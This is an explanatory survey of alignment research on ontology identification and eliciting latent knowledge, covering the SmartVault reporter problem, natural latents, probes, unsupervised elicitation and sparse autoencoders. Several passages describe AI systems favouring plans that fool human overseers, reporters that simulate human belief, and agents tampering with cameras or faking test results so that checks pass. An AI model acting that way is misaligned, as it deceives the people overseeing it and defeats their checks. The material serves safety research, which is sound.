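To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayesian network, but with different variables. The predictor has a variable for every position in space, which records what is there. People have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". At least two reporters could then do well in training:

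- The *direct translator* goes through the predictor's positions, finds the diamond and checks which of the human options fits.
- The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Would a viewer think so? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
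| A robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A robber covers the lens with a crude photograph and takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| A robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy | No | Yes | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters give the same answers to them, so adding more cases like these wouldn't separate the two. The fourth case would, but people would wrongly label it "yes", so including it would reward the human simulator. If 10 of 1,000 labels were wrong in this way, the direct translator would match 99 percent of the labels and the human simulator would match all of them.

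If training produces the human simulator, the search program may again favor plans that fool people. The goal then fails the second condition for a solution, which requires it to track the same external facts.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that this will happen, only that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. They reject any method for which they can construct a plausible case of failure, because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI systems surpass people. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but give little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. They also restrict the problem to questions with clear answers. For example, the reporter should answer that a stolen diamond is missing, but it doesn't have to answer whether carbon-14 diamonds are diamonds.

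### Better labels and simpler reporters

One way to separate the two reporters is to get correct labels for cases that would fool a viewer. A person could operate the vault, try to deceive a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities and the operator uses one that the viewer doesn't think to check. A reporter that imitated the viewer would give the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitated an ideally careful person, who checks all hundred, would match every label and still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

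People could also use AI assistants to learn more science, so that they could understand more facts. This might take far more computing power than training the predictor did, because gradient descent may find some facts more easily than human science does. Or people could adopt the model that predicts best, whatever it contains. But that model might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, and people could label only the video. Like de Blanc's agent, they would have a goal that their new model doesn't define.

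The designers could instead use a penalty to break the tie. Training would look for the reporter *r* that minimizes

$$\text{error}(r) + k \cdot \text{cost}(r)$$

where *k* sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters have the same error on the training data, so the cost decides between them. If the cost is complexity, the direct translator seems to have an advantage, because it needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones, while the human simulator needs an entire model of how people think. However, the dictionary gets longer as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, and the model of people stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the human simulator is the simpler of the two.

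A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more hopeful. The direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning from scratch. If the training questions are hard enough, that difference might make the penalty favor the direct translator.

They also consider penalizing a reporter that waits for the finished video. The predictor may infer that a robber has taken the diamond long before it predicts what the camera will show, so the direct translator should be able to answer earlier. But suppose a robber first makes the camera permanently show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been altered, it is certain what people will believe but not whether the theft will happen, so a reporter that answers as soon as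 it can predict human opinion would be faster than the direct translator.

The report expressed optimism that a year's work would bring significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. It gave no confident estimate of how much ontology identification contributes to the whole problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and mentioned both 50 and 5 percent of the remaining difficulty as possibilities.

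### Can a narrow dataset be enough?

A response to the report, *implications of automated ontology identification*, argues that no automatic method could both solve the problem from a limited set of easy examples and guarantee its answers. It defines an automated ontology identifier as a procedure that takes a predictor and correct labels for an *easy set* of cases, and returns a reporter. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes", and it must answer "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

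Such a procedure could extend its own training data:

1. It finds a reporter from the easy set $E_0$.
2. The reporter answers "yes" to a new case. The guarantee makes this answer correct, so the case can join the labelled data, which now cover a larger set $E_1$.
3. The designers train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and repeat the procedure with $E_1$.

If a suitable predictor can always be found while any cases remain, the process can continue until it covers every case. Some of those cases would be so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them, and how people revise a concept depends on what they want it for.

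In an example from the discussion below the post, a plan for robotic surgery would turn a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would work, so the dog would seem healthy, but its molecules would also be mirrored, so it couldn't live on any food on Earth and would starve. No one would mind if a diamond were changed in the same way. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, or to know when to stop extending them, a system would need to know what people want from dogs and diamonds. Yet the training data contained only answers to factual questions, such as whether a diamond was in a vault. Because it is unclear where the information about values would come from, the post concludes that a procedure of this kind is probably impossible, though it offers no formal proof. It doesn't rule out that people could work out the translation themselves by studying a network piece by piece.

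Several commenters objected that repetition can't create information, so if a later "yes" is justified, the original data must already have justified it. The post's writers agreed that no procedure can do better than the best possible inference from its data, but they said this doesn't settle how much information the data contain. Another commenter pointed to the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, but a reporter could be useful without satisfying it, by answering many hard questions before reaching a limit.

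Another objection was that the set of cases changes during the argument. The post begins with questions that have objective answers, which excludes asking whether a diamond is in the vault after someone has ground it to dust, but its conclusion is about questions whose meaning depends on human values. If those cases were excluded from the start, the reporter wouldn't need information about values to answer the rest. One commenter suggested letting the reporter say "ambiguous". A planner could then choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe, and nobody would have to define every borderline case.

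The writers replied that recognizing an ambiguous case is itself a question of values. A reporter should accept a dog or a diamond that has been moved, but it should accept a mirror-image version only of the diamond. This is a good reason to doubt that a reporter could accept exactly the right cases, but it is a weaker objection to an overly cautious reporter, which would reject the mirror-image diamond along with the mirror-image dog. The writers themselves objected to forbidding all very unusual plans because such a system would be less competitive than one with fewer safeguards.

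The guarantee also has to be almost perfect. A commenter calculated that if a reporter makes one mistake in 1,024 answers, its chance of adding half a million cases without error is about $10^{-223}$.

### Translation by a matrix

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* gives an exact definition of a correct translation for a simple kind of ontology. It describes each possible course of events $\xi$ by a list of numbers, which measure how strongly various features are present. Let $\hat\lambda(\xi)$ be the list for the AI's features and $\lambda(\xi)$ the list for the human's. A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix $\Psi$ such that, for every $\xi$,

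$$\Psi\,\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)$$

For example, suppose the AI has three features: a diamond on the pedestal, a diamond elsewhere in the room, and a glass copy on the pedestal. The human has two: a diamond in the room, and a stone on the pedestal. The translation is

$$\Psi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a robber leaves a glass copy and takes the diamond, the AI's list is (0, 0, 1). Multiplying it by $\Psi$ gives (0, 1), which means there is a stone on the pedestal but no diamond in the room.

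The same matrix translates the goal in the other direction. Suppose the human values a diamond in the room at 10 and a stone on the pedestal at 0. Multiplying (10, 0) by the transpose of $\Psi$ ($\Psi$ with its rows and columns swapped) gives (10, 10, 0). In the AI's terms, a diamond is worth 10 wherever it is in the room, and a glass copy is worth nothing. De Blanc asked for a method that matches properties instead of whole states, and this definition specifies what such a method would have to find.

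The paper also deals with people's mistaken beliefs. Someone who sees a video of the glass copy may believe that the diamond is safe and rate the outcome 10. If the AI attached that rating to what really happened, it would learn to value glass. The paper proposes attaching the rating to what the person believed instead. In human features, the belief is (1, 1), and the AI could describe it in its own features as (1, 0, 0), a diamond on the pedestal. The translation is *belief-compatible* if $\Psi$ also converts the AI's description of each belief into the human's. Here $\Psi$ converts (1, 0, 0) into (1, 1), so the rating becomes evidence that the person values diamonds.

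This can fail if the person never notices an important feature. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer rates pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability. Her ratings are then consistent with any opinion about vulnerabilities, including that they are good. Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, as long as the AI has a correct model of what she notices in each piece.

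The definition assumes that every human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's features. Suppose a person wants a matching pair of earrings and has no use for a single one. If the AI's features are "left earring" and "right earring", each must have a weight of zero because one earring is not a pair, but then two earrings also add up to zero. A linear translation is possible only if the AI already has a feature for the pair. More generally, the human's concepts need counterparts in the AI's model, and theorems about *natural latents* guarantee such counterparts only under certain conditions.

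Even when a correct matrix exists, the designers may not be able to identify it. Suppose none of their labelled cases contains a glass copy. Then the third number in the AI's list is zero in every case, so the third column of the matrix doesn't affect any answer. A matrix whose first row is (1, 1, 1) fits the data as well as the correct one, even though it counts glass as diamond. This is a small example of the problem of the two reporters. The paper suggests using large pretrained models to supply the AI's features and its model of human beliefs, but presents this as a preliminary proposal for others to test.

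### Reading a network with a probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one concept from a network's activity. It resembles a single row of the translation matrix, estimated from examples. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure for finding out whether a language model represents the correctness of an answer. The researchers pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, run the text through the model, and record its activity at the last word or word fragment as a list of numbers *h*. For each layer of the network, they fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

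$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for incorrect ones. They then keep the layer whose probe best separates the two on a separate set of questions. If *h* were (1.5, 1), with weights (2, −1) and a constant of zero, the sum would be 2 and the probe would give the answer an 88 percent chance of being correct. Real networks have thousands of such numbers.

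A probe could act as a human simulator even though a weighted sum is too simple to contain a model of how people think. A language model learns from human writing and has to predict what people will say, so it may already represent what they would believe. In that case, the probe only has to read that representation, and a penalty on the probe's complexity wouldn't prevent this.

Some researchers try to avoid human labels altogether. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, presents each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probe's outputs for the two versions. Training minimizes

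$$[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first part is small if the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and outputs of 0.9 and 0.9, which contradict each other, give a loss of 1.45. A probe that tracks truth should have a low loss, but so should one that tracks what most people believe, because people who accept a claim usually reject its opposite.

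### Tests with poor or missing labels

The most encouraging result comes from a related method that doesn't use probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model search for labels that are logically consistent and that it can predict from one another. On a task where the model could outperform people, five annotators labelled 48 training examples with 53.8 percent accuracy and 100 test examples with 60 percent accuracy. The unsupervised method reached 80 percent, the same as with correct labels, while prompting the model with the annotators' labels didn't bring out its full ability. With only 100 test examples, human accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the gap is 20 points.

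The same work includes a task designed to defeat the method. The model compares pairs of poems, and the "better" one is always the one that mentions the sun. That preference isn't part of the model's idea of a good poem, so a search for consistent labels can't find it. Such a search can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it gives the model no information about which concept the designers meant.

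*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when another concept is more prominent than truth. It compared CCS and other unsupervised probes with several prompting methods and with probes trained on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. All the methods used versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model, that had not been trained to follow instructions. Probes trained on correct labels for the hard task served as an upper limit.

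In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model had to judge two solutions to a school maths problem, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers chose one of the two at random and added a statement that a character in the prompt agreed with it. In other versions, they added extra punctuation or changed the tense. None of these changes was related to correctness, but the methods did worse, especially when the added feature was prominent. The version with the character is a small example of the SmartVault problem, because a method that follows the character's agreement reports an opinion instead of which solution is correct.

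Another experiment used political statements that were true or false and leaned left or right. The prompt set which of the two properties the model had to judge. Most methods picked up political leaning in both cases, so they did well when the task was to judge leaning and badly when it was to judge truth. They also tended to find toxicity in news comments when the prompt was about something else.

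Canavan and colleagues then varied the share of safe examples in the training data for detecting malicious computer commands, setting it at 50, 99 or 100 percent. A vault's records would probably resemble the 99 or 100 percent case, since most days pass without a robbery. A final test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. These judgements have no objective answer, so a good method should report low confidence on them. A designer would want the same low confidence about whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

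No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining several unsupervised probes, or adding the easy labelled task to them, helped only partly. The tests also gave the unsupervised probes an advantage. CCS can find a direction that separates true claims from false ones without revealing which end is "true", so the researchers used the correct answers to choose the better end. A designer without correct answers would have to guess, and a wrong guess would reverse every answer about whether the diamond is safe.

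A probe can also be accurate for a trivial reason. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes, meant to help find where a model's reasoning goes wrong, with a simple rule based on length. Each probe ran on two sets of inputs with five random starting points, and the rule beat the probes in all 20 runs. Some training labels had marked correct answers as incorrect, but correcting them changed no reported result by more than about two percentage points. Without the comparison to length, a probe that beat chance might have looked like a successful translator. Each of these experiments also examined a network at one stage of training, but a goal attached to a probe would have to keep working as the network learned more.

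## When a concept is guaranteed to carry over

A designer who attaches a goal to a network's concept of diamond needs some reason to expect the concept to survive further learning. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a concept must carry over from one model to another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain their observations with different *latent variables*. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself observed directly, such as a planet's mass for an astronomer who sees only points of light. Under these conditions, Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of his can calculate hers. Alice's model could be the one in which the designer wrote the goal, and Bob's the one that the system has learned since.

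In general, there is no guarantee that a concept will carry over from one model to another. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 1975 paper by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for the point that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions even if their internal structures are radically different. In practice, though, concepts often converge. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already picked out most of the things it might refer to. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar representations. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when we can rely on this convergence.

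### Two conditions and a theorem

Suppose a stone is either diamond or glass, with equal probability. One laboratory tests whether it scratches glass, and another tests whether it conducts heat well. Diamond passes both tests and glass fails both. Each laboratory also records the colour of its lamp, which is red or white at random. Let $X_1$ be the first laboratory's record and $X_2$ the second's.

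A latent $\Lambda$ meets the *mediation* condition if the two records are independent once one knows its value:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

It meets the *redundancy* condition if one can work out its value from either record alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. In this example, the stone's material is one, but it is easy to find latents that fail:

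| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The stone's material | Yes | Yes |
| The material and the colour of the first lamp | Yes | No, because the second record doesn't mention the first lamp |
| A constant with the same value for every stone | No, because one test result still predicts the other | Yes |

The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of records, and that both their latents meet the mediation condition. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

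To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know the value of Bob's latent. The two records are then independent, so Alice's two ways of calculating her latent, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$, are independent too. If each gave the answer "diamond" 70 percent of the time, they would disagree 42 percent of the time, like two tosses of a biased coin. But they always agree, so the value of Bob's latent must determine the answer, which means that Alice's latent is a function of his.

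The proof that the redundancy condition is necessary relies on Bob being free to make an odd choice of latent, the entire first record $X_1$. This meets the mediation condition because someone who already knows $X_1$ can't learn anything more about it from $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$, and this is the redundancy condition.

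If Alice's latent included the colour of the first lamp, the guarantee would fail when Bob's latent covered only the material. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the theorem also has to assume mediation for Alice's latent. Otherwise her latent could be a constant, which is a function of any latent Bob might have but contains no information.

The argument that Alice's latent carries over uses only the redundancy of her latent and the mediation of Bob's. A designer could therefore use a goal term that explains very little, as long as each of two observations reveals it.

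If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and the observations determine which values match. De Blanc's map between models could match diamond with glass when the agent's sensors didn't distinguish them. Natural latents avoid that mistake because the records that mean "diamond" to Alice also determine the value of Bob's latent. But they avoid it by excluding the difficult case of a diamond in a sealed box. The camera outside doesn't reveal whether the diamond is there, so the theorem gives no guarantee about it.

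### Two thousand tosses of a coin

Real observations seldom reveal a latent with certainty, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, the average surprise in bits when one learns a value. Let $\epsilon_{red}$ be the most uncertainty that either observation leaves about Alice's latent, and let $\epsilon_{med}$ be the information that the two observations still share once one knows Bob's latent. Then

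$$H(\Lambda_{Alice} \mid \Lambda_{Bob}) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

The left side is the uncertainty remaining about Alice's latent given Bob's. If both errors are zero, this uncertainty is also zero, which gives the exact theorem.

They illustrate the bound with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias corresponds to Bob's latent and the first batch's majority to Alice's. The tosses are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{med}$ is zero. The two batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The bound is twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

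Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 bits is enough, since the first batch determines its own majority. The true figure is about 0.04 bits. Someone who knew the coin's bias and guessed the majority would be wrong just over 1 percent of the time.

Neither the majority nor the exact bias is a natural latent. The majority fails the mediation condition. If the first batch contains 900 heads, one should expect about 900 in the second, but knowing only that the coin lands "mostly heads" isn't enough to predict that. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only 0.9 of them.

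The exact bias fails the redundancy condition, because 1,000 tosses of a nearly fair coin determine its bias only to within about 0.03. A colleague whose latent was the list of Carol's first 1,000 tosses could predict the second batch as well as Carol could after seeing the first, but couldn't calculate the exact bias. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

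An exact natural latent exists only when the observations obey a fixed constraint and are otherwise independent, as with the two laboratories' records. Approximate ones should be more common. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any small region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the movements of molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant one. Temperature is therefore one of the best candidates for a concept that carries over, even though De Blanc introduced ontological crises with an agent that controls temperature. Any quantum model that makes the same predictions about two distant regions and fully explains the connection between them must contain enough information to calculate the temperature.

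The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so grouping them helps. For a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two observations of 500 rolls each.

### Weaker conditions and connected concepts

Sometimes an observation reveals everything relevant about a latent but not its exact value. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a room's temperature, which affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the number of degrees. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent "stochastic", and one that meets the stricter redundancy condition "deterministic". If the mirror and your skin react at about the same temperature, whether the room is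 colder or warmer than that is a deterministic latent.

Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data than deterministic ones, so it would be useful if finding a stochastic latent guaranteed that a good deterministic one existed. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in it that October. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) recovered one step of the proof by using that divergence to measure the approximation errors.

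In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof of the whole claim in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most *C* times that of any stochastic one. Lorell proved this with *C* = 1,771. Contributors soon reduced *C* to 96 and reported that it can't be lower than about 1.95.

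The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the size of *C*. Suppose a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. With a *C* of 96, the guarantee limits the deterministic latent's error only to 0.96 bits, which is of little use for a yes-or-no concept that contains at most one bit. If *C* is close to 2, as Lorell's numerical tests suggest, the limit is 0.02 bits. A commenter has extended the result to any number of observations. Another suggested a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent would have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, but a counterexample refuted it.

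A world-model usually contains many connected concepts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains *condensation*, a theory by Sam Eisenstat that covers them together. Each latent has a list of the observations it helps to explain. In a perfect condensation, for every set of observations, the information in the latents that contribute to the set adds up to the information in the observations themselves.

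The summary gives an example of 36 points on a plane that form four clusters of the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. Latents for the position of each cluster, the position of each group and the common shape score well, because even one point shows roughly where its cluster is. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on the later points, because so many variables contribute to them.

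If two agents both have perfect condensations, each concept in one agent's model, taken together with the broader concepts above it, is a function of its counterpart in the other agent's model. For a diamond maximizer, the concepts taken together might be "diamond", "crystal" and "solid". The agreement between two natural latents is a special case. When the condensations are imperfect, some of a concept's information may be in neighbouring concepts, so recovering it may require looking at several of them.

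### Human values as functions of latent variables

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth considered the goal-writer's problem from the human side and argued that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own world-models. People care about trees and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how these things really are, including whether people they will never meet are happy.

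This makes it hard for an AI to learn values by asking. Suppose it shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If the pictures don't show a genocide in a distant country, the person can't take it into account. If a few pictures show news reports of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people want killings kept out of the news. The AI could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they can't predict all the consequences. Some actions don't even fit people's models of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's model.

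Wentworth describes a dilemma in which an AI may predict badly if it adopts the human's world-model, but if it uses its own, the human's values may not apply to anything in it. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, for instance, and the AI's model might not contain ghosts. The *pointers problem* is to work out which latents in a model correspond to something in the world or in another model, and what they correspond to. It is close to ontology identification, but it starts from the concepts in a person's head instead of a goal already written down.

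He was more hopeful about trees, because even an alien with a very different world-model could notice that trees are a recurring pattern and that examining one gives information about others. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* generalizes this idea. According to Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an abstraction usually summarizes whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away, and such summaries can be short. The hypothesis is that most human concepts work this way, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones. If so, many goal terms would have counterparts in a later world-model without any effort by the designers.

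A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) thought a strong version of the hypothesis was probably false. People have almost identical brains, yet their languages, cultures and academic fields divide the world differently, and an AI's architecture would probably differ from a brain far more than one brain differs from another. In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results but criticized the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to AI safety. Wentworth largely accepted their criticism that some of the programme's central claims lacked theoretical support.

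The theorem about natural latents doesn't assume that different minds converge, so it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell do expect convergence, though they don't prove it. Their reason is that a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between two observations, so a system that can carry only a little information from one to the other will tend to represent that variable.

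### How much this helps a goal-writer

The theorem is most useful for the kind of change that Yudkowsky expected first, in which a system finds a more efficient way to store the information it already has. Its predictions stay the same, so the old and new models agree, as the theorem assumes. If either of two observations is enough to tell whether a stone is diamond, and the new model fully explains the connection between those observations, the model must contain that information even if it no longer represents individual atoms.

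But the information may be no easier to find in the new model's latent than it was in the observations. The latent could be a complete recording of one laboratory's test, and the function that the theorem guarantees would then have to recognize diamond from that recording. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

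New physics is a harder case because it usually changes some predictions. The two models need to agree only about the chosen observations, so a theory that revises the behaviour of distant stars can leave the guarantee about diamond intact. But even a small disagreement about those observations violates the theorem's assumption. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader hoped for a version of the theorem that tolerates small disagreements, so that an AI only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world would have to contain their concepts for it. The reply was that the theorem doesn't hold in general when predictions agree only approximately, although a version based on Solomonoff induction does hold.

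Another limitation is that the theorem concerns a fixed set of probabilities, which an agent's actions can change. The scratch test and the heat test agree as long as nobody tries to fake the results. An agent that wants stones to count as diamonds could coat glass with a hard film that passes the scratch test but not the heat test. The two records would then disagree about the material, and the redundancy condition would fail.

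The approximate version is even more vulnerable, because its error is an average. Suppose a translation is perfect except when someone has tampered with a camera, which happens in one case out of 10,000, and that in those cases it is no better than a coin toss. The average uncertainty is only 0.0001 bits. But an agent that benefits from tampering can make tampering the usual case, so the small average error won't protect the designers.

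It is also unclear how many of the things people value meet the redundancy condition. A commenter on LessWrong noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. Happiness is an example. Suppose one observation is a person's conversation at work and the other is a video of them at home. Someone miserable but polite may seem cheerful at work, so the conversation alone doesn't reveal how happy they are. Longer records or brain measurements might reveal more, but Wentworth and Lorell don't show that happiness meets the condition for any pair of observations.

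*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples, and very rarely considering friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes working through a wider set of examples more rigorously. The list starts with balls and oranges, includes both dogs in general and one particular dog, and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

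Readers suggested harder cases. One doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction, since stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. A mind with no interest in sitting might have no reason to group them. Another proposed "honesty" and asked whether an ant trap is dishonest. The trap makes ants carry home poison they mistake for food, but most people wouldn't call the person who set it a liar, perhaps because they don't regard ants as creatures they communicate with. This reader worried that a superintelligent AI could regard people in the same way. Its concept of honesty might then match ours in every conversation between equals but not apply to anything it told us.

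## What trained networks show about concepts splitting and refining

A theorem can guarantee that a concept carries over only when the theorem's assumptions hold, so designers would also want to know what happens to concepts inside real networks. Researchers have reported many cases in which one concept in a network seems to become several. They found some by examining the same network with a more detailed tool, some by following one network as it learned, and some by comparing separate networks. Only a change in one network as it learns is an ontological shift, because a more detailed tool can reveal distinctions that were already there, and two networks can differ without either having changed.

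### A more detailed tool on the same network

A language model represents each word or word fragment it reads as a long list of numbers, and most of these numbers don't correspond to a recognizable concept on their own. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that redescribes the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry has a direction in the model's activity, and an entry that responds to one recognizable concept is a *feature*. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere began to use this method on language models in 2023. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, give a common version:

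$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + c)\big) + b$$

Here *x* is the model's list of numbers, from which $W_{enc}$ computes a score for every dictionary entry. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* highest. $W_{dec}$ then adds up the directions of the remaining entries, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants *b* and *c* until the result, $\hat{x}$, is close to *x*. Researchers label the entries after training by reading the texts that activate them most, without having specified any concepts in advance.

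A larger dictionary often has several specialized features where a smaller one has a single feature, which is known as *feature splitting*. Suppose a model's activity is (1, 0.2) for diamonds in jewellery and (1, −0.2) for diamonds in drill bits. A dictionary with one entry for both, in the direction (1, 0), misses each by 0.2. A dictionary with two entries can describe both exactly, though the model is the same. Ognev and colleagues found two features for the word "United" in their dictionary, and warn that the number of features overstates the number of concepts.

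When a designer attaches a goal to a feature, the size of the dictionary can determine which diamonds the goal covers. With the smaller dictionary, the goal covers all diamonds, but with the larger one, the designer may pick the jewellery feature and leave out the drill bits.

David Chanin and colleagues described a related error, *feature absorption*, in 2024. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues argue in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) that it arises when one concept includes another and the autoencoder has to use few entries. Suppose every crystal adds (1, 0) to the model's activity and a diamond also adds (0, 1), so that a diamond produces (1, 1). The autoencoder could describe a diamond with two entries, "crystal" and "diamond", but it can get the same result with only one, in the direction (1, 1). Its "crystal" feature then responds to quartz and salt but not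 to diamonds, although the model represents all three as crystals. A goal attached to that feature would ignore diamonds because of how the autoencoder works.

Two autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random numbers from which training starts. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were the same. The effect appeared in several layers of three language models and with several types of autoencoder. The TopK type depended more on the starting numbers than an older type did. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down a model's activity, but not a complete list of the units the model uses. Patrick Leask and colleagues also argued in 2025 that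 sparse autoencoders don't yield one canonical set of units.

Feature splitting can still provide evidence about a network. If the finer features describe the network's activity better on new texts, that activity must contain the finer distinction. But this doesn't show when the network learned the distinction or whether the network uses it.

### Coarse distinctions before fine ones

In 2019, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published a mathematical theory predicting that deep linear networks learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. They studied these networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because the equations for their learning have exact solutions.

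Suppose a network has to learn which properties four things have:

| | Diamond | Ruby | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has mass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is a mineral | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is alive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is pure carbon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains aluminium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bears acorns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, breaks this table into independent patterns and gives each one a strength. The pattern that all four things share has a strength of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. The difference between minerals and living things has a strength of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The difference between diamond and ruby and the difference between oak and rose each have a strength of 1.

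The network learns each pattern independently of the others. Let *s* be a pattern's strength in the data and *a* the strength the network has learned so far. The pattern has to pass through two layers of weights, and if the two layers contribute equally, *a* grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2}{\tau}\,a\,(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. Growth is slow at first because *a* is small, and slow again at the end because little remains to be learned. If *a* starts at $a_0$, the learning curve is

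$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

The network has learned half of a pattern at time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

With a starting value of 0.001, the network has half learned the difference between minerals and living things at $2.15\,\tau$, but takes until $3.45\,\tau$ to half learn the difference between diamond and ruby. At $2.15\,\tau$, it has learned only 7 percent of the difference between diamond and ruby, so a designer who looked for its concept of diamond then would find something that responds almost equally to rubies. By $3.45\,\tau$, it has learned 99 percent of the difference between minerals and living things.

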